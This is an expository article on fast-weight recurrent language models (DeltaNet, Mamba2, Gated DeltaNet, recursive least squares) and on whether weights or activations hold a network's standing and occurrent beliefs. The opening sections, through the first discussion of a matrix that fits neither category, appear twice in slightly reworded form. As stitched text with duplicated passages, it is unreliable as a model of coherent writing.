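# Fast-weight recurrent states and learning at inference time

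## Weights, activations and the two senses of belief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. In most such networks, training sets the weights, the numbers that govern every calculation, and nothing changes them afterwards. Some recurrent language models instead keep a running memory of the text in a matrix of weights that they update at every step. Engineers use this design because a memory of fixed size keeps the amount of computation per step the same however long the text grows. The design also matters to philosophy of mind, because a common proposal about where a neural network would keep its beliefs depends on a clear distinction between the weights and everything else.

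### What changes while a network runs

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The basic step in a layer is to multiply the incoming vector by a matrix, whose entries are called weights. The resulting numbers are called activations. They are specific to the token and the text it appears in, so the same weights produce different activations for a different token.

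During training, the network predicts the next token of existing text. A learning algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and put the model to use. Weights that change only during training are called slow weights.

A recurrent network needs one more ingredient, because it reads one token at a time and has to keep something of what came before. What it keeps is the recurrent state, a store of fixed size that it carries from each token to the next. In the simplest version the state is a vector, *s*, and the network computes it like this:

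$$s_t = \sigma(W^R s_{t-1} + W^I x_t)$$

Here *x* is the vector for the current token, the two *W*s are matrices of slow weights, and σ is a fixed function that squashes each number into a limited range. The new state is a mixture of the old state and the new token, and the slow weights settle the proportions. (Nobody uses this bare version in practice, since it trains badly over long sequences, but its successors share the outline.)

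Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, sort the quantities in a sequence model into three groups: values that exist for only one time step, a state that persists and changes from step to step, and parameters that stay frozen after training. In a conventional recurrent network, only the state vector carries information forward while the model is in use. Such a network learns in training and only computes afterwards, in the sense that its weights stay the same however long a user types.

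That description is a little too simple even for ordinary models. A trained model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often do the next one correctly, with all its slow weights unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning, though it is reasonable to question whether it is really learning. The description is still physically accurate, in that any adaptation a conventional network makes during use happens in its activations and state.

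### Keys, values and queries

Many current models compute three vectors from each token to store and retrieve information in memory. The key is the address under which the model stores something, the value is the content it stores there, and the query is the address it looks up to retrieve content.

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare the arrangement to a book with an index. The index entries are the keys, and the text on the pages is the value. A reader who wants to know about snails matches a query, the word "snails", against the entries and turns to the page listed. The entries are in alphabetical order, which makes a subject easy to find but gives no information about it. Keeping the entries separate from the text is useful because an entry has to be easy to distinguish from its neighbours, while the text has to be informative.

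The comparison is imperfect because a reader either finds an entry or doesn't, whereas a network's query matches every key to some degree. The network scores each match, usually by multiplying the query and key number by number and adding the results, and returns a blend of all the values, weighted toward the best matches. The blend is close to a single stored value if one key scores far above the rest, but it mixes several values if their keys are similar.

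Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, keep a separate key and value for every token in the text so far, like a book that gains an index entry and a page with every word read. This memory grows with the text, and so does the work of searching it. A recurrent model has to fit everything into a memory of fixed size.

### Occurrent and standing belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, which need not involve conviction or reflection. For example, people believe that they have heads, though most rarely think about it.

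A belief can be standing or occurrent. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of his belief that Paris is the capital of France. This is a standing belief, which he holds even while he is asleep and his mind is not using it. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, he is in an occurrent state, meaning one that is active at the time.

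The distinction follows a more general one between what a thing is prone to do and what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with a runner. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first sentence still depends on the second in one way, because it is false if there are no conditions under which Corina would run the mile in that time. The same entry says that many people think of memory here as a warehouse, where a standing belief is an item on the shelf. The belief becomes occurrent when the mind fetches it for reasoning or planning, and stops being occurrent as soon as attention moves on, though it stays on the shelf.

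The warehouse is a substantial commitment, and not everyone accepts it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is explicit that the distinction presupposes that beliefs can be stored. Whether storage is what matters depends on what a belief is, and there are two main camps:

- Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions, chiefly to act as if it were true, and on some versions also to think and feel accordingly.
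- Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, which plays the right part in reasoning and action.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply both views to artificial systems. A dispositionalist who cares only about behaviour and its links with other mental states requires no particular internal structure for belief, but a representationalist has to examine the system's internal structure.

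Many authors call standing beliefs "dispositional", but accepting that such beliefs exist doesn't make someone a dispositionalist. The warehouse picture, for example, is representationalist. Strict dispositionalists have trouble with occurrent beliefs. If a belief is just a pattern of dispositions, then a passing thought that Paris is the capital of France manifests the belief and may not itself be a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Chalmers prefers to call the occurrent state a judgement and keep "belief" for the standing one, which avoids the difficulty.

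### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems by working out their propositional attitudes, meaning what they take to be true, what they aim at, and how probable they take things to be. Many people deny that an AI system has a mind, and therefore that it has beliefs, so he allows for "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Researchers can then ask where a network's attitudes are without first settling whether it has a mind.

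Chalmers says that a network's activations would encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode its dispositional ones. He puts this in two parenthetical sentences and does not argue for it, presumably because it looks obvious. The mapping bears on his larger project, a "thought logger" that would list an AI system's attitudes over time. He notices that the full list might never end, because a system that believes *p* arguably also has a standing belief in "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One remedy he considers is to log only the occurrent attitudes, which, given his mapping, would mean watching the activations.

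Two experiments that Chalmers discusses for other reasons show why the mapping is attractive. In the first, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular fact from the network's activations. A probe could detect whether there was a black tile on a given square. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white tile there, the network's moves changed accordingly. The activations therefore contained information about the current state of the board.

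The second experiment concerned a lasting fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers traced this fact to a middle layer of a language model and retrained that layer to produce "Rome" instead. The altered model then advised flying to Rome to see the tower. That looks a lot like changing a standing belief by changing weights. The belief was strangely narrow, though, because the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when the prompt started with Rome and left the model to supply a tower's name.

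Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, makes the same mapping and adds a mechanism. In his idealised case, a model reads "Michael Jordan plays". One layer combines the two names into a single feature, a direction in the activations that stands for Michael Jordan. The feature's strength then multiplies a row of weights, and the result adds further features, such as playing basketball, to the activations. The link from Jordan to basketball is in the weights even when the model is processing nothing about Jordan, and it has an effect when the Jordan feature becomes active. Beckmann takes this to be what a standing belief would look like in a network, and leaves careful study of the idea for later work.

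The word "stored" may be misleading. As Beckmann says, multiplying by a matrix can equally well be read as combining many inputs into each output, with no recall involved. He suggests a test that might separate the two readings, roughly by checking whether one input accounts for most of an output, but he has not run it.

The idea is older than language models. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *Connectionism and phenomenal experience*, distinguished "activation pattern representation", which is transient, from "connection weight representation", which makes up a network's long-term memory. Their subject was consciousness in brains, and they quoted Dan Lloyd's 1995 proposal that conscious states are patterns of activation while the unconscious consists of capacities latent in the weights. They also noticed that weights differ from a warehouse, where items are stored separately and do nothing until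 somebody fetches them. Every weight contributes to everything the network has stored, and because the weights determine how the network responds to any input, everything in them is in a sense always at work.

### The assumption, and a matrix that breaks it

The mapping uses the single boundary between activations and weights to draw two distinctions, one between what is active now and what is not, and the other between what the network has just worked out and what it acquired earlier. The idea of belief doesn't guarantee that these distinctions coincide. A person can acquire a belief and stop thinking about it within a few seconds, and the belief is then recent but inactive.

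## Weights, activations and the two senses of belief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. In most such networks, training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in every calculation, and they stay fixed afterwards. But some recurrent language models keep a running memory of the text in a matrix of weights that they change at every step as they read. Engineers use this design because a memory of fixed size keeps the amount of computation per step the same however long the text grows. The design also matters to philosophy of mind, because a common proposal about where a neural network would store its beliefs assumes that the weights can be clearly separated from everything else in the network.

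### What changes while a network runs

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The basic step in a layer is to multiply the incoming vector by a matrix, whose entries are called weights. The resulting numbers are called activations. They are specific to this token in this text, so a different token gives different activations even though the weights are the same.

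During training, the network predicts the next token of a text, and a learning algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token. The algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and put the model to use. Weights that are learned in training and stay fixed during use are called slow weights.

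A recurrent network needs one more ingredient, because it reads one token at a time and has to keep something of what came before. What it keeps is the recurrent state, a store of fixed size that it carries from each token to the next. In the simplest version the state is a vector, *s*, and the network computes it like this:

$$s_t = \sigma(W^R s_{t-1} + W^I x_t)$$

Here *x* is the vector for the current token, the two *W*s are matrices of slow weights, and σ is a fixed function that squashes each number into a limited range. The new state is a mixture of the old state and the new token, and the slow weights settle how the two mix. (Nobody uses this bare version in practice, since it trains badly over long sequences, but its successors share the outline.)

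Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, sort the quantities in a sequence model into three groups: values that exist for only one time step, a state that changes and persists from step to step, and parameters that stay frozen after training. In a conventional recurrent network, only the state vector carries information forward while the model is in use. The weights don't change, even if a user types for an hour. In this sense, the network learns during training and only computes afterwards.

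That way of talking is slightly too simple even for ordinary models. A trained model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often do the next one correctly, even though none of its slow weights have changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, though it is fair to ask whether it really is learning. Either way, a conventional network adapts during use only through its activations and state.

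### Keys, values and queries

Many current models compute three vectors from each token to store and retrieve information in memory. The key is the address where the model stores something, the value is the content it stores there, and the query is the address it looks up to retrieve content.

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare this kind of memory to a book with an index. The index entries are the keys, and the text on the pages is the value. A reader who wants to know about snails matches the query "snails" against the entries and turns to the page listed. The entries are in alphabetical order, which helps the reader find a subject but gives no information about it. Keeping the entries separate from the text is useful because the entries have to be easy to tell apart, while the text has to be informative.

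A network's query matches every key to some degree, whereas a reader looking up an entry either finds it or doesn't. The network scores each match, usually by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding up the results. It then returns a blend of all the values, in which those with the best-matching keys count most. The blend is close to a single stored value if one key scores far above the rest, but it mixes several values if their keys are similar.

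Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, keep a separate key and value for every token in the text so far. The key is used to look up the token, and the value is the content retrieved. This memory grows with the text, and so does the computation needed to search it. A recurrent model has to fit everything into a memory of fixed size.

### Occurrent and standing belief

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. This attitude need not involve conviction or reflection. For example, people believe that they have heads, though most rarely think about it.

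Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two ways of believing. He has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even while he is asleep and the belief is not active. When he judges that France has won more medals than Australia, he is in an occurrent state, meaning one that is active at the time.

The distinction follows a more general one between what a thing is prone to do and what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with a runner. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is in bed, whereas "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first sentence still requires that she would run a mile in that time under some conditions. The entry also describes a common picture of memory as a warehouse, in which a standing belief is an item on the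 shelf. The belief becomes occurrent when the mind fetches it for reasoning or planning. It stops being occurrent as soon as attention moves on, but it stays on the shelf.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states that the distinction between the two senses of belief presupposes some way of storing beliefs. This is a substantial assumption, and how much storage matters depends on what a belief is. There are two main views. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having suitable dispositions, chiefly to act as if it were true, and on some versions also to think and feel accordingly. Representationalists hold that it means having an internal representation with that content, which plays the right part in reasoning and action.

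In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply both dispositionalism and representationalism to artificial systems. For a dispositionalist who does not require conscious feeling, a system needs no particular internal structure to have beliefs, while a representationalist has to examine that structure to decide whether it has them.

Many authors call standing beliefs "dispositional", but a person can accept that there are dispositional beliefs without being a dispositionalist. The warehouse picture, for example, is representationalist. Strict dispositionalists have trouble with occurrent beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a belief is just a pattern of dispositions, then a passing thought that Paris is the capital of France is a manifestation of the belief and may not itself count as a belief. Chalmers leans towards calling the occurrent state a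 judgement and keeping "belief" for the standing one, which avoids the difficulty.

### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems by working out their propositional attitudes, meaning what the systems take to be true, what they aim at, and how probable they take things to be. Many people deny that an AI system has a mind, and therefore that it has beliefs, so he allows for "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In a thin sense that few would dispute, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Researchers can then ask where a network's attitudes are without first settling whether it has a mind.

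Chalmers suggests that a network's activations would encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode its dispositional ones. He says this in two parenthetical sentences and does not argue for it, presumably because it looks obvious. The mapping bears on his larger project. He would like to see a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's attitudes over time, but he notices that the full list might never end, because a system that believes *p* arguably also has a standing belief in "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One remedy he considers is to log only the occurrent attitudes, which under his mapping would mean watching the activations.

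Two experiments that Chalmers discusses for other reasons show why the mapping is attractive. In the first, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read particular facts from its activations. A probe could detect whether there was a black tile on a given square. When the researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white tile there, the network's moves changed accordingly. The activations therefore contained information about the current state of the board.

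The second experiment concerned a lasting fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers traced it to a middle layer of a language model and retrained that layer to produce "Rome" instead. The altered model then advised flying to Rome to see the tower. That looks a lot like changing a standing belief by changing weights, but the belief was strangely narrow. When a prompt mentioned Rome and left the model to name a tower there, it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

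Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests the same mapping and adds a mechanism. In his idealised case, a model reads "Michael Jordan plays". One layer combines the two names into a single feature, a direction in the activations that stands for Michael Jordan. The strength of that feature then multiplies a row of weights, which adds to the activations further features such as playing basketball. The link from Jordan to basketball stays in the weights even when the model is processing nothing about Jordan, and it takes effect when the right trigger arrives. Beckmann thinks a standing belief might look like this in a network, but he leaves careful exploration of the idea for later work.

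The word "stored" calls for caution because, as Beckmann says, the same multiplication can equally well be read as combining many inputs into each output, with no recall involved. He sketches a test that might separate the two readings (roughly, whether one input accounts for most of the output), but he has not run it.

The idea is older than language models. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *Connectionism and phenomenal experience*, distinguished "activation pattern representation", which is transient, from "connection weight representation", which makes up a network's long-term memory. Their subject was consciousness in brains, and they quoted Lloyd's 1995 proposal that conscious states are patterns of activation while the unconscious consists of capacities latent in the weights. They also noted that a network's weights do not hold one item each, since every weight contributes to everything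 the network has stored. And because the weights determine how the network responds to any input, everything in them is in a sense at work whenever the network runs. This makes the weights unlike a warehouse, where an item does nothing until somebody fetches it.

### A matrix that fits neither place

The mapping uses the boundary between activations and weights to draw two distinctions. It separates what is active now from what is not, and what the network has just worked out from what it acquired earlier. For beliefs, these two distinctions need not coincide. A person can form a belief and stop thinking about it within a few seconds, so the belief is recent but inactive.

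In a frozen network they do coincide, because engineers fix the weights before use begins and the activations arise during use. O'Brien and Opie assumed much the same timing for brains, where synapses shape activity in the short term and change over the longer term. The state vector of a conventional recurrent network is a slight complication, since it carries information from earlier tokens. But the network computes it in the same way as its other activations, so it can be grouped with them without much distortion.

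Matrix-memory models are harder to classify. Irie and Gershman describe them as two networks in one. A slow network, with frozen weights, computes a key, a value and a query from each token. The model uses the key and value to update the weight matrix of a second, fast network, and in some versions the update rule also corrects what the matrix already stores. The model then retrieves information by multiplying the updated matrix by the query. These fast weights, which typically start at zero, are the model's recurrent state. DeltaNet and Mamba2 are examples of this family.

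Irie and Gershman liken the fast weights to synapses that change quickly and hold short-term memory. They also remark that the matrix, if flattened into a single long vector, looks like the state of an ordinary recurrent network.

Suppose such a model reads a message saying that someone's sister arrives on the 6:40 train, then a long recipe for onion soup, and then a question about when to be at the station. If the model can still answer, the arrival time was stored in the fast weights while the model read the recipe. The slow weights don't contain it, because training fixed them before anyone wrote the message, and the activations for "onion" or "simmer" need not contain it either. The stored time resembles a standing belief, since it is in a weight matrix while nobody is asking about it. But the model acquired it only a moment ago, and has been multiplying by that matrix and rewriting it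 at every word of the recipe.

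## How the delta rule writes and corrects associations

Suppose that, partway through the soup recipe, the sender of the message adds that the train is late and will now arrive at 7:15. The model's fixed-size memory already holds 6:40. If the model simply adds the new time, a later question about the arrival will bring back a mixture of both. The delta rule reduces this problem. The model first looks up what the memory currently returns for the key, then changes the memory in proportion to the difference between that value and the new one.

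### From fast weights to DeltaNet

In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed networks in which the effective strength of a connection is a slow weight multiplied by a fast one that depends on context. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut (1987) added the two weights instead, and studied how such a network responds to retraining. Irie and Gershman point out that Hinton and Plaut's fast weights differed from the slow ones only in their learning rate. The same training algorithm adjusted both sets, and the network could not learn how its fast weights should change.

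In 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a slow network with a fast one and trained the slow one by gradient descent. Producing each change to the fast weights separately would take a lot of computation, because even a 128-by-128 matrix has 16,384 entries. So the slow network outputs just two vectors, and multiplying each number in one by each number in the other gives a full matrix of changes. Researchers now call those vectors the key and the value.

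Ba and colleagues returned to fast weights in 2016 and noticed a connection with attention, the operation in which a transformer matches a query against its keys. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues simplified attention so that it needs less computation on long texts, and called this version a linear transformer. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that the linear transformer is mathematically the same as Schmidhuber's memory, apart from a normalising step. They also changed the memory's write rule to the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960. The resulting model is now known as DeltaNet.

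This history comes largely from people with a stake in it. Schmidhuber coauthored the 2021 paper, and Irie coauthored that paper and, with Gershman, the later review. But readers can check the equivalence themselves with a few lines of algebra.

### Adding associations to a matrix

The simplest way to store a key and a value is to add their product to the memory:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

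Here *S* is the matrix of fast weights, and *k* and *v* are the key and value for the current token. The outer product *v k*ᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th entry of *v* times the *j*th entry of *k*. To read from the memory, the model multiplies *S* by a query, *q*.

If the memory holds a single association, the result is *v*(*k* · *q*), which is the value scaled by the match score, or dot product, of key and query. A query identical to a key of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with it, so the memory returns the value exactly. After many writes, the memory returns a sum over everything it has stored:

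$$S_t q = \sum_i v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

A transformer's blend differs mainly because the match scores first pass through a function called softmax, which exaggerates their differences so that the best match dominates. Irie and Gershman show that without softmax, the transformer's growing list of keys and values gives exactly the same output as one matrix of fixed size. Keeping the whole list helps only because softmax can pick out a single entry.

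The additive memory has no such sharpening. Its answer is clean only if the query is orthogonal (at right angles) to all the other keys, so that its dot product with each of them is zero. At most *d* vectors can all be orthogonal to one another in *d* dimensions, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that a memory with *d*-dimensional keys will make retrieval errors once it holds more than *d* associations. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh call these errors "memory collisions" in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024).

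Models reach this limit quickly. A layer usually runs several memories, called heads, side by side. The model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B model lists a dimension of 128 for each head in these layers, so no head can keep more than 128 keys fully separate. An email of about a hundred words has roughly that many tokens.

The additive memory has a second problem, which arises even with one key, because it adds a new value to the old one instead of replacing it. A real memory has many rows, but the arithmetic is the same in each, so this example uses a single row of two numbers, and each value is one number. The row starts at (0, 0). Writing the value 3 at the key (1, 0) changes it to (3, 0), and writing 5 at the same key changes it to (8, 0). The query (1, 0) now returns 8, which is neither of the stored values. Writing 2 the second time would have made the query return 5, but the model would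 first have had to find out that the memory already returned 3, and the additive rule has no step for that.

### The delta rule as a gradient step

To correct a memory, the model needs a measure of how wrong it is. The usual choice is half the squared distance between what the memory returns for a key and the value it should return:

$$L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k - v \rVert^2$$

Gradient descent reduces an error like this by finding how it changes with each weight and moving the weights the other way. The entry of *S* in row *i* and column *j* affects only the *i*th number of the output, and it does so in proportion to the *j*th number of the key. The derivative for that entry is therefore the *i*th number of *Sk* − *v* times the *j*th number of *k*. Putting all the entries together gives the gradient, (*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ. One step of size β against the gradient gives the delta rule:

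$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Multiplying both sides by the key shows what the memory will return for it after the write. If the key has length 1, the result is

$$S_t k_t = (1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

The memory now returns a blend of its old output and the new value, and the write strength β sets the proportions. At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 the new value completely replaces the old output.

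In the small example, with β = 1, the first write changes the state from (0, 0) to (3, 0) as before. At the second write, the memory returns 3, which is 2 less than the new value, so the rule adds 2 and the state becomes (5, 0). The query then returns 5. With β = 0.5, each write corrects half the difference between the returned value and the new one. The first write raises the returned value from 0 to 1.5, and the second raises it from 1.5 to 3.25.

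The slow weights compute β, the key and the value from the current token. A model can therefore learn to write strongly when it reads a new arrival time and weakly when it reads a word that adds no information.

A DeltaNet therefore involves two kinds of gradient descent. In ordinary training, which researchers call the outer loop, the slow weights change so that the model predicts the next token better. In the inner loop, which runs whenever the model reads, the fast weights take one step per token to reduce the recall error above. The target in the inner loop is a value that the model has computed with its own slow weights. It isn't the next token, and it isn't a fact that anyone has checked. A memory could therefore have no recall error at all and still contain nothing useful, if training had not already shaped the keys and values. (The same recipe works if the memory is a small neural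 network instead of one matrix, as in some test-time-training layers and in Titans.)

The additive write is a gradient step too. In Irie and Gershman's comparison of update rules, it reduces −*v*ᵀ*Sk*, which falls without limit as the memory's output grows in the direction of the value. The gradient doesn't depend on what the memory already holds, so the additive rule makes the same change whether the memory's current output is right or wrong. Under the delta rule, the size of the change depends on the memory's error and is zero when there is no error.

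The length of the keys also matters. If the key in the example were (2, 0), writing 3 at β = 1 would give the state (6, 0), and the same key would then return 12. Writing the same pair again would make it return −24, and each further repetition would triple the error. Schlag and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each key by the sum of its components. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) scales every key to length 1, which Irie and Gershman also recommend.

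Some versions let β go as high as 2. Values above 1 overshoot the target, which can be useful. If the memory returns 5 and the model writes 0 with β = 2, the memory afterwards returns −5, and the same write again brings it back to 5. By flipping the sign each time an event happens, the memory can track whether the event has happened an odd or even number of times. Irie and Gershman consider the wider range crucial for this kind of computation, though the Qwen Team keep β between 0 and 1.

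### What a correction does to other keys

We now return to the state (5, 0), which the delta rule reached with β = 1, and write the value 10 at a new key, (0.6, 0.8). This key also has length 1, but it overlaps with the old key, with a dot product of 0.6.

The memory has never stored anything at the new key, yet it returns 0.6 × 5 = 3. The target is 10, so the error is 7. The rule adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), and the state becomes (9.2, 5.6). The new key now returns 10, but the old key, which returned 5 before the update, now returns 9.2, even though the input contained nothing new about it.

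The general formula is short. After a write at key *k*, the answer for any other key *k′* changes by

$$\beta\,(v - S k)\,(k \cdot k')$$

The change is proportional to the error at the new key and to the overlap between the keys. When there is an error to correct, only keys orthogonal to the new one are guaranteed to return the same values as before. If the model had written 10 at (0, 1) instead, the state would have become (5, 10), and both keys would have returned the right values.

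The delta rule still does better than plain addition. If an additive memory starts at (5, 0) and adds the value 10 at key (0.6, 0.8), it becomes (11, 8). It then returns 13 instead of 10 for the new key and 11 instead of 5 for the old one. With β = 1, the delta rule gets the most recent association right and leaves any error in the older ones.

Some overlap between keys is useful. If a model stores an arrival time under a key for "the train", it can retrieve that time with a slightly different key for "her train" only if the two keys overlap. Training can teach the slow weights to produce similar keys for related things and nearly orthogonal keys for unrelated ones. But at most *d* keys can be orthogonal to one another, so in a long text some unrelated things will always have overlapping keys.

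The error at the old key in the example was also avoidable. The state (5, 8.75) returns 5 for the old key and 10 for the new one, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8.75 = 10. The delta rule didn't reach this state because it corrects the error only for the current pair. Repeating the two writes would bring the state closer and closer to it, but the model makes only one pass through the text. Writing 5 at the old key again and then 10 at the new one would cut the error at the old key from 4.2 to about 1.5, and each further round would reduce it by the same factor.

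### Clearing the memory with a decay gate

The delta rule edits the memory at one key at a time, so it can't quickly clear many old associations. When a document moves to an unrelated subject, the associations from the previous subject stay in the matrix and interfere with new ones until later writes happen to replace them.

Mamba2, another matrix-memory model, uses the additive write but first multiplies the whole matrix by a number α between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. An α near 0 clears the memory quickly. Because α scales every association by the same factor, the model can't discard one without weakening all the others.

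Yang and colleagues combined the two methods in Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The Qwen Team describe the update as a sequence of steps. The model shrinks the old matrix by α, looks up what the shrunken matrix returns for the key, and writes β times the remaining error. When α is 1, this is the ordinary delta rule. If α is 0.9, β is 1, and the state is (5, 0), writing a value of 10 at the key (0, 1) gives (4.5, 10). The old and new keys are orthogonal, so the write leaves the old association unchanged, but the decay shrinks it by a tenth. How long an association lasts over many steps depends on the values of α that the model produces.

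To compare the three designs, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could retrieve one item hidden in a long text. The item was a pass-key, a number, or a UUID, which is a long random identifier. The percentages below are for texts of about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Pass-key | Number | UUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule, no decay) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
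| Mamba2 (additive, with decay) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule and decay) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

The pass-key test surrounds the item with repetitive filler, so there is little to clear from memory and decay only hurts retrieval. DeltaNet still retrieved 98.8% of pass-keys at 8,000 tokens, while Mamba2 fell to 30.4%. In the number test, where the surrounding text is more varied, DeltaNet did worst, and Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with decay, did far better than either method alone. But its score dropped to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens, and no model did well on UUIDs. The decay gate gives the model more control over what it forgets, but it does not enlarge the matrix.

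The gated version of DeltaNet has outperformed the original on language modelling. But in unpublished experiments with certain game environments, Irie and Gershman found that decay hurt performance, so they suggest trying both versions.

Slow processing had also held DeltaNet back. Each delta-rule write depends on what earlier writes left in the memory, which seems to force a computer to process tokens one by one, and modern chips are fast only when they can process many at once. In 2024 Yang and colleagues introduced an algorithm that avoids this problem. It cuts the text into chunks, uses matrix algebra to compute the combined effect of all the writes in a chunk, and passes the resulting state to the next chunk. The result is mathematically the same as writing token by token. Gated DeltaNet uses an extension of this algorithm.

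### Solving for every association at once

The state (5, 8.75) fitted both associations exactly, and there is a standard method for finding such states. Instead of reducing the error for the current pair, it finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all the pairs so far. This is a least-squares problem. Recursive least squares solves it one pair at a time, without going back over the text:

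$$g_t = \frac{P_{t-1}k_t}{1 + k_t^\top P_{t-1}k_t}$$

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,g_t^\top$$

$$P_t = P_{t-1} - g_t k_t^\top P_{t-1}$$

The middle line is the delta rule, except that it writes the error along a vector *g* instead of along β times the key. The extra matrix *P* records which directions earlier keys have used. It starts as a large multiple of the identity matrix, which penalizes large weights only very slightly, and it shrinks in every direction in which the model writes.

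Suppose the memory in the example has stored only the value 5 at key (1, 0), so the first direction is in use and the second is free. For the new key (0.6, 0.8), *g* is very nearly (0, 1.25), which is orthogonal to the old key. The error is 7, as before, so the rule adds 7 × (0, 1.25) = (0, 8.75). The state becomes (5, 8.75), which stores the new association and leaves the old one intact.

Least squares does not treat a later write as a correction. If the model writes 3 and then 5 at the same key, least squares treats them as equally good measurements of one quantity and returns their average, 4. For the message about the train, it would average 6:40 and 7:15 and return a time just before 6:58. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, which gives older pairs less weight. A factor of 0.5, for example, moves the answer from 4 to about 4.3. A smaller factor brings it closer to 5, but it also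 makes the memory lose old associations that were still correct.

The table shows what each rule returns after writing the value 3 at key (1, 0), then 5 at the same key, then 10 at key (0.6, 0.8). The decay rate α is 0.9 for the rules that use it, β is 1, and recursive least squares has no forgetting factor.

| Rule | First key after two writes | First key after all three | Second key |
|---|---|---|---|
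| Additive | 8 | 14 | 14.8 |
| Additive with decay | 7.7 | 12.9 | 14.2 |
| Delta rule | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Gated delta rule | 5 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Recursive least squares | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the later message is a correction, the right answers are 5, 5 and 10, but no row has all three. The delta rule handles replacement well but overlap badly, and recursive least squares does the opposite.

MesaNet is a language-model layer that takes the least-squares approach. According to Irie and Gershman, it computes its output by using an explicit solver to find the optimum of an objective, whereas DeltaNet takes a single step. One way to do this for a least-squares objective is to keep running sums of *v k*ᵀ and *k k*ᵀ and solve a set of linear equations for each query. The recursive method gives the same answer, but both methods require the model to store a second matrix and do more computation per token.

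Longhorn finds the exact optimum, but only for the current token, by balancing the recall error against a penalty for moving far from the previous state. Yang and colleagues note that the resulting update closely resembles the delta rule. The only difference is the step size, which is β/(1 + β*k*ᵀ*k*) instead of β and so shrinks as the key gets longer. With the key (2, 0) and the value 3, where the plain delta rule overshot to 12, Longhorn's update (again with β = 1) returns 2.4. It can't overshoot, but because it optimizes for one token at a time, a new key can still disturb old associations whose keys overlap with it.

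### Delta-rule layers in current models

Widely available models now use Gated DeltaNet. Qwen's card for Qwen3.5 4B lists 32 layers in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Qwen kept combining Gated DeltaNet with attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model, released in August 2026 as a preview of the next generation, also uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers.

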